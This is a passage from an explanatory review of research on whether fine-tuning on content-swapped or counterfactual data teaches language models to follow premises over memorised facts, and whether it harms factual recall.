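Weighted by the number of items, the average falls from 0.585 to 0.351. The smaller training set doesn't explain the pattern, because leaving out "necessary assumption" removes 227 examples and lowers the score by 0.06, while leaving out "weakens" removes 218 and lowers it by 0.39. "Weakens" is the only relation in which the premise counts against the passage, so training on the other three does little to prepare a model for it. Skill seems to carry over to similar relations but not much further. When the prompt contained solved examples instead of an instruction to reason in steps, the model never trained on "weakens" got only 1 of the 72 items right, compared with 54 after full training.

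*MATHEMAGIC* is closer to content swapping, because its altered rules make remembered answers wrong. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) took sums from school mathematics problems and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. One rule changes the sign of every result. Under another, numbers are written backwards, so 123 + 10 means 321 + 1 = 322, which is written 223. The model has to work out the rule from solved examples.

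The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 sets of eight solved examples for each rule, and compared it with the standard instruction-trained version of the same model. They ran three experiments:

- **Training on all nine rules.** Accuracy rose by up to 60.6 points on the training problems. On new problems with the same rules, it usually rose much less, and it fell by 21.4 points for the rule that swaps two digits.
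- **Training on one rule.** Accuracy on the other rules fell.
- **Training on eight rules and testing on the ninth.** Accuracy fell by 25.5 points on the digit-swapping rule and rose by 0.4 on a rule that replaces each result with a remainder. The clear exception was the change of sign, which improved by 31.3 points.

The fine-tuned model learned particular rules but not the general skill of working out new ones. Part of the drop in performance may come from a lack of instruction training, because the researchers fine-tuned the base model and compared it with an instruction-trained version.

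The task is also harder than NLI in one way, because the model in *MATHEMAGIC* has to discover the rule, whereas an NLI model is given the premise. GPT-4o-mini reached 71.4% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, but only 47.3% with 512 examples and no rule. The fine-tuning experiments tested only whether models can discover rules, so they are weaker evidence about whether a model can learn to follow a stated premise.

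O'Brien and colleagues also tested arithmetic with the signs replaced by letters, so that "5 + 4" became "5 A 4", and compared this with a version in which familiar signs exchanged meanings. With eight examples, Qwen2.5-72B got 96.4% right with letters and 28.8% with exchanged signs, so it learned new symbols much more easily than it overrode old ones. The letters are like pseudo-words and the exchanged signs are like swapped names, so a good score on pseudo-words alone would be poor evidence that a model can set its memories aside. Llama-3-8B's results on unbelievable syllogisms with real nouns are stronger evidence.

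### Adding the model's own inferences

Fine-tuning also transfers narrowly when it teaches facts. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", although it answers easily when the original sentence is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues studied this gap with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025).

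One study used 2,200 short documents about an invented world, which copy the structure of real categories but replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. A document might state that "gruds" are a type of "abmes", in place of dogs and mammals. The tests covered things the documents imply but do not state, such as reversals and syllogisms. The model generally did better with a sample of the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. On reversed questions about a separate set of fictional celebrities, it was almost always wrong after fine-tuning and almost always right with the data in its prompt.

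The researchers then used the better mode of learning to improve the other, in three steps:

1. Give the model one sentence and ask for rephrasings and reversals.
2. Give it the whole dataset together with one document, and ask for everything that follows from that document.
3. Add these inferences to the training data and fine-tune on the larger set.

After this, fine-tuning often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt, although questions about categories with only one known fact remained hard. A developer could treat entailment rules the same way. For the rule about assassination, the model could add a pair stating that anyone who did not die in London was not assassinated there. The training data would then include negation and a second direction of inference, both of which Cheng and colleagues' prompt format lacks.

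However, the benefit seems limited to the material that the added inferences cover. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about two invented worlds, 7,140 for each, and added inferences for only one of them. The added inferences helped with that world, but on the other they gave no measurable improvement over plain fine-tuning.

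Training the model to reason did carry over. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering 974 questions about the first world. It then did about as well on the second world, which was not used in this stage. The comparison models also received reinforcement learning but wrote no reasoning, so the written reasoning accounts for the difference between them. The two worlds had different words and some different kinds of properties but the same overall shape, so the experiment shows transfer to new facts more than to new logical forms. On pure reversals, which no chain of known facts can solve, the model still did much worse than it did with the documents in its prompt.

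### Practice in fictional worlds

The strongest evidence of transfer to a different task also comes from reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about invented people and tested them on questions about Wikipedia articles.

Their main training set is PhantomWiki. A program invents 25 people, writes an article about each, and generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The prompt contains all 25 articles, and answering takes one to nine steps between articles. The model receives a reward only for its final answer. As with pseudo-words, the model has no memorised facts about the invented people to recall. Three other training sets contain arithmetic word problems, family trees, and puzzles about people who always lie or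 always tell the truth. Each set has 10,000 questions.

Training on any of the four sets improved results on all five tests of multi-step questions with real text. Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 score of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, by 56% to 131% of its starting value. One of the tests, CofCA, uses questions that people rewrote so that facts memorised from Wikipedia would not help.

The training method mattered as much as the data. Most of the content-swapped experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer. Kabra and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the same arithmetic problems. The table gives accuracy on new arithmetic problems and F1 on HotpotQA, whose questions each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Both scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

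| | Arithmetic: before | Supervised | Reinforcement | HotpotQA: before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the smaller model's arithmetic more than reinforcement learning did, but it helped much less with HotpotQA, and it slightly lowered the larger model's HotpotQA score. A model that learns to reproduce solutions may pick up surface features of arithmetic problems, while one that has to work out the answer itself practises connecting facts. If the same holds for NLI, training on content-swapped data might transfer better with reinforcement learning than with the supervised training that Cheng and colleagues used.

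Some of the gain comes from learning to present answers correctly. The tests count only answers inside special markers, so Kabra and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for using the markers. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's HotpotQA score from 2 to 43 without any practice in reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B's score barely changed (36 to 38), so its gain from arithmetic must come mostly from reasoning. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the same is true of every model that already used the markers. This is less certain for Qwen3-1.7B. Its score rose from 59 to 64 with the reward for markers alone, compared with 67 after arithmetic training. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise from 59 to 64 may be partly chance.

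These results suggest that the gains come more from practice in reasoning than from invented content. Training on arithmetic problems improved the reading of Wikipedia articles, even though the problems contain no facts that compete with what a model has memorised. Kabra and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on real questions from the test domain works better than training on fictional ones. The advantage of fictional data is that a program can write any number of questions, with correct answers, at almost no cost.

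Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, criticised earlier programmed logic exercises for using an arbitrary selection of deduction rules. They chose rules from formal logic that can be combined over several steps to derive every other rule. Models trained on their exercises acquired a more general reasoning ability, but some aspects of reasoning did not improve. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) describes a more varied successor and reports substantial gains for the best models of its time. Both sets separate logic from world knowledge, as pseudo-words do, but they also give models a lot of practice in multi-step deduction, so the gains could come from either.

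### Separating the swap from the practice

A model that improves after content-swapped training may have learned to ignore its memories, or it may have had more practice. Training on the same rules with their original names would distinguish these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues did not include this control. If a model scored 60 without training, 68 after training with the original names and 71 after training with swapped names, practice would account for 8 points and the swap for 3.

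The paired test set SynthWorlds gives a second way to check. It has two sets of multi-step questions with the same structure, one about real entities and the other about fictional ones. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which trains AI agents in fictional worlds, tests them on both sets. If a model scores 70 on the real set and 50 on the fictional one, memory probably accounts for much of the 20-point difference. Training that raises both scores equally has improved reasoning in general, while training that raises only the fictional score has made the model better at working without memory.

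The table lists these and other controls, with the explanation that each one tests.

| Control | Rival explanation | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples with original names | Any correct practice would help | Shaikh and colleagues, roughly, for syllogisms with and without symbols |
| Equal number of ordinary examples | More data would help | Huang, Liu and Bowman, for label-flipping edits |
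| Shuffled rules | The format, or exposure to false statements, helps | Cheng and colleagues |
| Reward for format only | The model learned to present its answers correctly | Kabra and colleagues |
| Paired real and fictional tests | The model uses its memory better | *PhantomEnvironments* |

The first control matters most for the dispute over content swapping, but the evidence on it is the weakest because Shaikh and colleagues' comparison was inconclusive.

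### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems doesn't seem to teach models to follow a premise that contradicts their knowledge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewrote some of the test problems to include a false rule. One rewritten problem told the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 and not 14, but the model used the usual order. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on the normal problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

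The drop shows that models with high scores in mathematics can still have a strong tendency to answer from memory. The training did not discourage this tendency, because the usual rules of arithmetic were always correct in it. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the failure, since a model trained without it might do just as badly, and problems with strange rules may be harder for anyone.

To measure how far the gains spread, the same researchers trained on 2,000 similar problems and tested on five groups of 80 that were progressively less like them. The 7B model's gain over its untrained version shrank from 7.25 points on the closest group to 1.25 on the fourth, and became a loss of 2.5 points on the farthest. A difference of 2.5 points is only two problems, but the gain fell at every step, and the 3B model showed the same decline.

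Studies of documents that contradict a model's knowledge are more relevant to content swapping. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured how often three 7-billion-parameter models followed a text that contradicted their memory. They tracked this rate during instruction tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns to carry out users' requests. Llama2-7B's rate rose from about 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to around 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. On passages about invented world events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined.

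They attribute the decline to the mix of training examples. One passage might state that Emmy loved playing the violin and ask which instrument she played. The model has no stored information about Emmy, so it has to use the passage. If the passage is about Einstein, the model can use either the passage or what it learned in earlier training. Early in fine-tuning, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting these errors teaches it to use the passage. After that, most of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's, where using memory as well as the passage makes the model more certain of the answer. Further training then increases its reliance on memory. Removing the requests that call only for recall did not prevent the decline.

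This account suggests that content-swapped data should help, since every swapped example resembles Emmy's. Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding counterfactual examples to the instruction-tuning data, but the gains were limited to tasks similar to those examples. Training on altered passages did not solve other conflicts between a prompt and memory, such as a request to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow..." with "heavy" when the model expects "fonder".

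The saying is the closest of these tests to open-ended use, and it suggests that a model learns to prefer the prompt over its memory only in situations that resemble its training examples. A developer building an HR assistant would therefore need training examples that resemble staff questions about rulebooks, with some rules changed to unusual ones, because NLI pairs about Steve Jobs would probably not be enough.

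The order of training may also matter. If Goyal and colleagues are right about the cause, ordinary instruction tuning after content-swapped training could undo part of the benefit, because ordinary data contain many examples that a model can answer from memory. Standard benchmarks would not reveal the loss, since Llama2-7B's scores on them rose while it went back to answering from memory.

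## Does the training harm knowledge the model should use?

Training that weakens a model's reliance on memory could also stop it from using facts it needs. A company may want its assistant to take holiday rules only from the rulebook, but it still expects the assistant to give the correct date for Christmas Day. A useful model must set aside its stored knowledge, the facts held in its weights, when judging an inference, but use that knowledge to answer most of the questions people ask.

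Even NLI sometimes requires a stored fact. For example, recognising that "Anna flew to Rome" entails "Anna flew to Italy" requires knowing that Rome is in Italy. The entailment-graph data contain no such cases, because the premise and hypothesis always share the same two arguments. The random names also make every fact about those arguments useless. A model trained on these data could learn to disregard what it knows about people and places even when that knowledge is relevant.

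### Overriding one fact while using others

Selective override is the ability to set aside the one fact that a premise contradicts and keep using the rest. For example, the question "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" has the answer "Italy". To reach it, a model has to recall that the tower is in Paris, but use the premise instead of the stored fact that Paris is in France. A model that relies only on its memory will answer "France", while a model that ignores its memory can't connect the tower with Paris.

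In 2025, researchers tested this ability in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then to answer yes or no to whether some event causes a further one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with written explanations. The table shows the approximate accuracy for four kinds of premise, where guessing scores 50%.

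| Premise | Question | Relation to stored knowledge | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | Agrees | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | Adds something new | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Contradicts | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
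| Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | Irrelevant | High | Higher |

Fine-tuning helped GPT-4o accept new information but hardly helped it accept information that contradicts its existing knowledge. This is discouraging for content-swapped data, which is meant to teach models to handle such conflicts. However, the training set was very small. GPT-4o processed 160 examples three times, for a total of 480, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models processed 132,000.

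Some of the apparent errors may also be reasonable answers. A language model generated the chains of events, and the prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes another. Someone who accepts for the sake of argument that rain expands deserts could still doubt that it makes cacti grow. The best models of late 2026 may also handle such premises better than GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B worse at ignoring irrelevant premises, but it did not have this effect on GPT-4o. The Llama model is close in size and design to one that Cheng and colleagues trained, and the researchers used LoRA at the same rank of 8. In their summary, the researchers write that such fine-tuning often degrades stored knowledge. Their results don't support "often" for commercial-scale models, since GPT-4o improved or held steady on all four kinds of premise.

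### What small transformers learned instead

Companies train commercial models to be factually accurate, which may make the models reluctant to accept false premises. To rule out this influence, the same researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on data from an invented world.

The world is a random graph of entities and relations, each with its own symbol. A single link is an atomic fact, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in real-world terms. Two links in a row give an inferred fact, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in France". The models saw every atomic fact and some of the inferred ones, and trained until they could work out inferred facts they had never seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on equal numbers of three types of question:

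| Premise | Question | From the premise | From memory | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Spain | What language do people speak in Paris? | Paris's country | Spain's language | Spanish |
| Paris is in Italy | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris's country | The tower's city | Italy |
| New York is in Canada | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Nothing | The tower's city, Paris's country | France |

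The first question is debatable in ordinary English, since Parisians might go on speaking French under Spanish rule, but the rules of the invented world determine the answer.

The models first learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This gives the right answer for Italy but not for Spain or Canada, so it works on a third of the questions. With more training, they got better at questions like the one about Spanish and worse at questions like the one about Italy. Perhaps they had switched to looking up a fact about the premise's entity, which yields "Spanish" from "Spain" but can't yield "Italy" from "Italy".

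The models never became good at ignoring an irrelevant premise, although a third of the training examples required it. To see that a premise about New York is irrelevant to a question about the Eiffel Tower, a model has to find the tower's city and then notice that it isn't New York. The models learned to combine a premise with stored facts, but not to check whether the premise applied.

To check whether any further training would have damaged the models' memories, the researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained models on a control task, writing out the intermediate steps for ordinary two-step questions with no false premise. Accuracy on new questions reached 100%, so the failure comes from the counterfactual task and not from fine-tuning itself.

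But the results don't establish that the models forgot anything. A model that knows where the Eiffel Tower is will still answer "Canada" if it has learned to always use the premise. Asking the same questions without a premise, before and after the counterfactual training, would show whether the models lost facts or overuse the prompt, but the researchers report no such test.

GPT-4o did worst when a premise contradicted facts it had learned, answering sometimes from the premise and sometimes from memory. The small transformers followed the premise even when it was irrelevant. The researchers attribute the difference to the commercial models' factual training. If they are right, the risk of over-correction is greatest for base models without such training, like the LLaMA and PaLM models in which McKenna and colleagues first measured attestation bias.

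### Counterfactual examples in pretraining

The same questions did little harm when they were part of pretraining. The researchers mixed counterfactual examples covering 20% of the graph's links into the first stage of training, while the models were still learning the facts. Accuracy approached 100% even on each model's weakest type of question, with or without a special symbol marking the counterfactual examples. The models learned faster with the symbol.

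One possible reason is that a model learning facts and exceptions together can store them so that both stay usable. Fine-tuning has to fit the exceptions into weights that already hold the facts, and the researchers suspect that the new adjustments interfere with the old ones. They attribute the difficulty to pretraining in one sentence of their summary, but this contradicts their results, and they presumably meant fine-tuning. They also warn that counterfactual data in pretraining can harm factual performance, but they report no measurement of that harm.

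Few developers could use this remedy, because most start from a model that another company has already pretrained. The result also comes from an invented world of single-symbol facts, and it may not hold for a model trained on a large part of the internet. A laboratory that does its own pretraining could easily try the marker.

### Why content-swapped NLI is a different task

Content-swapped NLI doesn't require selective override. To judge whether "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London", a model only needs to know what the two verbs mean. It can always use its knowledge of words and ignore its knowledge of the people and places. In the Eiffel Tower question, by contrast, the model has to use one fact about a place and reject another.

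Content-swapped NLI is easier to learn because the answer is "True" or "False" and not a name from the premise, so the copying shortcut can't arise. But the training gives a model no practice in deciding when stored facts apply. The small transformers did get such practice and still failed, so a model without any is unlikely to learn the skill by accident.

The question format may limit the damage. All 11,000 of Cheng and colleagues' examples are questions about whether an if-then statement is true, and a model could learn to apply the new policy only to that format. Goyal and colleagues' finding that counterfactual training helps only on similar tasks also suggests a narrow effect. If the effect is that narrow, NLI training that fails to make an assistant follow its rulebook will probably also leave intact its knowledge of facts such as the date of Christmas.

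### Which studies tested factual recall

Most studies of content-swapped training didn't test recall, so they leave the question open. Cheng and colleagues tested attestation bias and NLI performance, but neither test shows whether a fine-tuned model can still answer "Where did Abraham Lincoln die?"

A low AttBias score can't show whether a model has learned to set its memory aside or has lost it. A model that had forgotten every fact about the people in the test would also score low, because it would have no memories to bias it. The attestation probe behind the score could help detect such a loss. If a model called far fewer true statements "true" after fine-tuning than before, it would have lost some of its knowledge or its access to it. The SNLI results offer slight reassurance, because the pairs in SNLI require common sense about everyday scenes, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B did no worse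 on them.

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured accuracy, reasoning biases and consistency after training on pseudo-words, but they did not measure recall of facts. Their models kept or improved their accuracy on syllogisms with true conclusions, though a model can get these right without knowing that the conclusions are true.

Research on reading passages also leaves this question open. *CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, using pairs of an original passage and a minimally altered one with a different answer. With 32 pairs, T5 models scored an average of 8.77 points higher in exact match on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, than models trained on original passages alone. Before training, the method discards an altered passage if the larger model doesn't give the new answer or could have guessed it without the change, which makes the examples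 better at teaching a model to read. But all eight test sets supply a passage, so the gains don't show what the models can answer without one.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) treats reducing reliance on memory as the goal for systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Its method trains a model on a dataset made up mostly of passages that contradict the model's stored knowledge. Weaker recall matters little if the system always has a reliable passage, but it matters more if the search finds nothing or finds a page that is wrong about something the model knew.

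### Weaker recall after training with passages

Better evidence of harm comes from a method that uses true passages. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) describes CINGS, a form of instruction tuning in which a relevant passage precedes each answer. The loss for ordinary tuning and for CINGS is, respectively:

loss = −Σ log P(tₖ | i, earlier words of the answer)

loss = −Σ log P(tₖ | i, c, earlier words of the answer)

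Here i is the user's request, c is the passage, and the sum runs over the words tₖ of the answer. In ordinary tuning, a model can lower the loss only by using or strengthening what it remembers, whereas with CINGS the passage contains the fact, so the model can lower the loss by using the passage.

The CINGS researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 29,000 examples. When given a passage, these models scored an average of 5.5 points higher than ordinarily tuned ones across 11 question-answering datasets. On questions whose passages conflict with common knowledge, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 75.1%. Without a passage, the CINGS models performed about the same as the ordinarily tuned ones or worse, which the researchers interpret as gradual forgetting.

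Changing the loss to cover the passage as well as the answer helped the model keep more of its knowledge but made it follow passages less faithfully. Training a model to predict a passage word by word rewards it for memorising the passage. These results suggest a trade-off between recall and attention to the prompt, at least in this kind of training.

The evidence for forgetting is still indirect, because the CINGS models were compared with ordinarily tuned models and not with themselves before training. The ordinary models had practised answering without a passage and may have learned new facts from the 29,000 answers, so some of the difference could be their gain rather than the CINGS models' loss. Standard tests wouldn't have revealed a problem in either case, since CINGS models averaged 68.4 and ordinary ones 68.2 on eight general benchmarks of common sense and science.

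The researchers also trained a model on counterfactual passages and answers, which averaged 53.6 over the 11 datasets, compared with 59.2 for the original passages and 49.1 for passages about invented things. The 59.2 matches the score they report for Llama 2 7B, which reached 52.9 after ordinary tuning, so the counterfactual version apparently gained less than a point. Most of the test passages were true, which favours a model whose memory still supports what it reads. Even so, the result suggests developers can teach a model to use passages without filling the training set with false statements.

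A failure to recall a fact also doesn't prove that the fact is gone. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models given identical training on new facts can differ in whether they later retrieve them, depending on the forms of request they trained on beforehand. Those controlled experiments tested facts learned in fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't attribute every failure of recall to this cause. If facts learned before fine-tuning behave similarly, a model trained on thousands of if-then questions may still have its facts but be worse at retrieving them for other kinds of request. A developer could check by asking for the same fact in several ways.

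### Training a model to give two answers

One remedy is to make a model report both sources. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained Google's T5 model with 11 billion parameters to give one answer from the passage and another from its memory. They used questions that people had typed into Google, and turned each into up to four training examples. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, these are:

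| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Unrelated, about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The altered passages use Longpre and colleagues' answer-swapping method. Unlike the entailment-graph data, these examples require the model to produce the true fact every time it reads a false one.

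The next table gives accuracy in percent. The last column covers only questions whose answers never appear in the training data, so a model can't score by repeating an answer from fine-tuning.

| Training | Original passage | Altered passage | Memory, no passage | Memory, new answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without passages | – | – | 27.69 | 9.76 |
| Original passages, one answer | 79.34 | 66.81 | – | – |
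| Original and altered, two answers | 80.37 | 76.92 | 20.73 | 7.40 |
| Original and unanswerable, two answers | 80.22 | 64.62 | 25.35 | 10.06 |
| All four kinds, two answers | 78.10 | 84.91 | 31.14 | 7.40 |

Training on all four kinds of example raised accuracy on altered passages by 18 points and lowered accuracy on original ones by about one. Some of that fall came from marking correct answers wrong. Of 73 questions marked wrong for this model and right for the ordinary one, 14 had answers that were correct but worded differently from the expected one, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte".

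The result for memory is less clear. The full model scored higher than the model trained only to answer from memory (31.14 against 27.69), but this doesn't show that counterfactual training is harmless, because the lead disappears on answers that were new to the models. The published percentages imply about 338 questions with new answers, of which the full model got 25 right and the memory-only model 33. That difference could easily be chance. Both scores are so low that most of the apparent recall must come from answers the models had seen in fine-tuning. There is also no score for T5 before any fine-tuning.

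The model trained on altered passages without the unanswerable examples had the worst recall when no passage was present (20.73). It had never seen a missing passage in training, and it gave the same answer twice in nearly every such case. This version is the most like plain content swapping, so the result suggests that a model trained only on conflicts may perform poorly when the prompt contains no passage.

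On altered passages, the full model usually gave different answers from the passage and from memory. The two matched in 18% of cases, compared with at least 92% for versions not trained on all four kinds of example. After reading that the actor Freddie Highmore was the first person to walk on the moon, the model correctly named Neil Armstrong from memory. In other cases, information from one source appeared in the answer meant to come from the other. When a passage credited Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud with psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both answers.

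The full model also recognised 99.5% of the unrelated passages as useless, whereas the small transformers never did this with irrelevant premises. Neeman and colleagues concede that their unrelated passages were easy to spot because they shared neither topic nor names with the question. An irrelevant premise about New York is much more similar to a relevant one about Paris. Neeman and colleagues' method works only for questions whose answers are names, dates or similar items.

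### Rotating original data back in

A simpler remedy is to keep showing a model ordinary examples while it learns from the edited ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, from December 2025, does this with ELECTRA-Small, a small text classifier, and SNLI examples edited to change their labels. Each of the three passes through the training data uses 14,631 original pairs that contain suspect phrases, the same number of edited versions, and a new sample of 29,262 ordinary pairs. The model therefore sees far more of SNLI than it would with a fixed mixture.

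The main measure is consistency, the share of cases in which the model labels both the original pair and its edited version correctly. If a model gets 90 of 100 originals and 85 of the 100 edited versions right, its consistency can be anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on how many of the mistakes fall on the same cases.

| | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Accuracy on the edited set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
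| Before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned without the ordinary pairs | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a rotating sample | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Rotation kept the whole gain in consistency and reduced the drop in accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 5.3 points to 1. Without rotation, that accuracy kept falling as the number of edited examples grew.

The paper calls that loss catastrophic forgetting, but a change in the mix of labels may explain part of it. The editing procedure never produces a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the edited set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model trained on that set alone may learn to choose "neutral" too rarely. Rotation raises the neutral share to a quarter. The loss is also in NLI accuracy, not factual knowledge.

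The idea could still apply to stored knowledge. A developer could mix ordinary factual questions, without a passage, into a content-swapped training set, using new questions for each pass. The unanswerable examples in *DisentQA* are similar, since each one trains the model to give the true answer. Factual questions test a different skill from NLI, so they would not go back to rewarding the model for using memory to judge an inference.

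### Switching between models

Developers who use LoRA can also protect stored knowledge by removing the added matrices, which restores the original model exactly. A company could therefore avoid any harm that Cheng and colleagues' training did to recall by using the matrices only for questions about a document. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* recommends the same arrangement for CINGS, with the matrices used only when a passage is available.

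That rule is easy to apply when a system supplies the passages itself, but less reliable when users paste text into a chat and ask about both the text and the world. It also can't help with the Eiffel Tower question, because answering it requires both the premise and stored knowledge.
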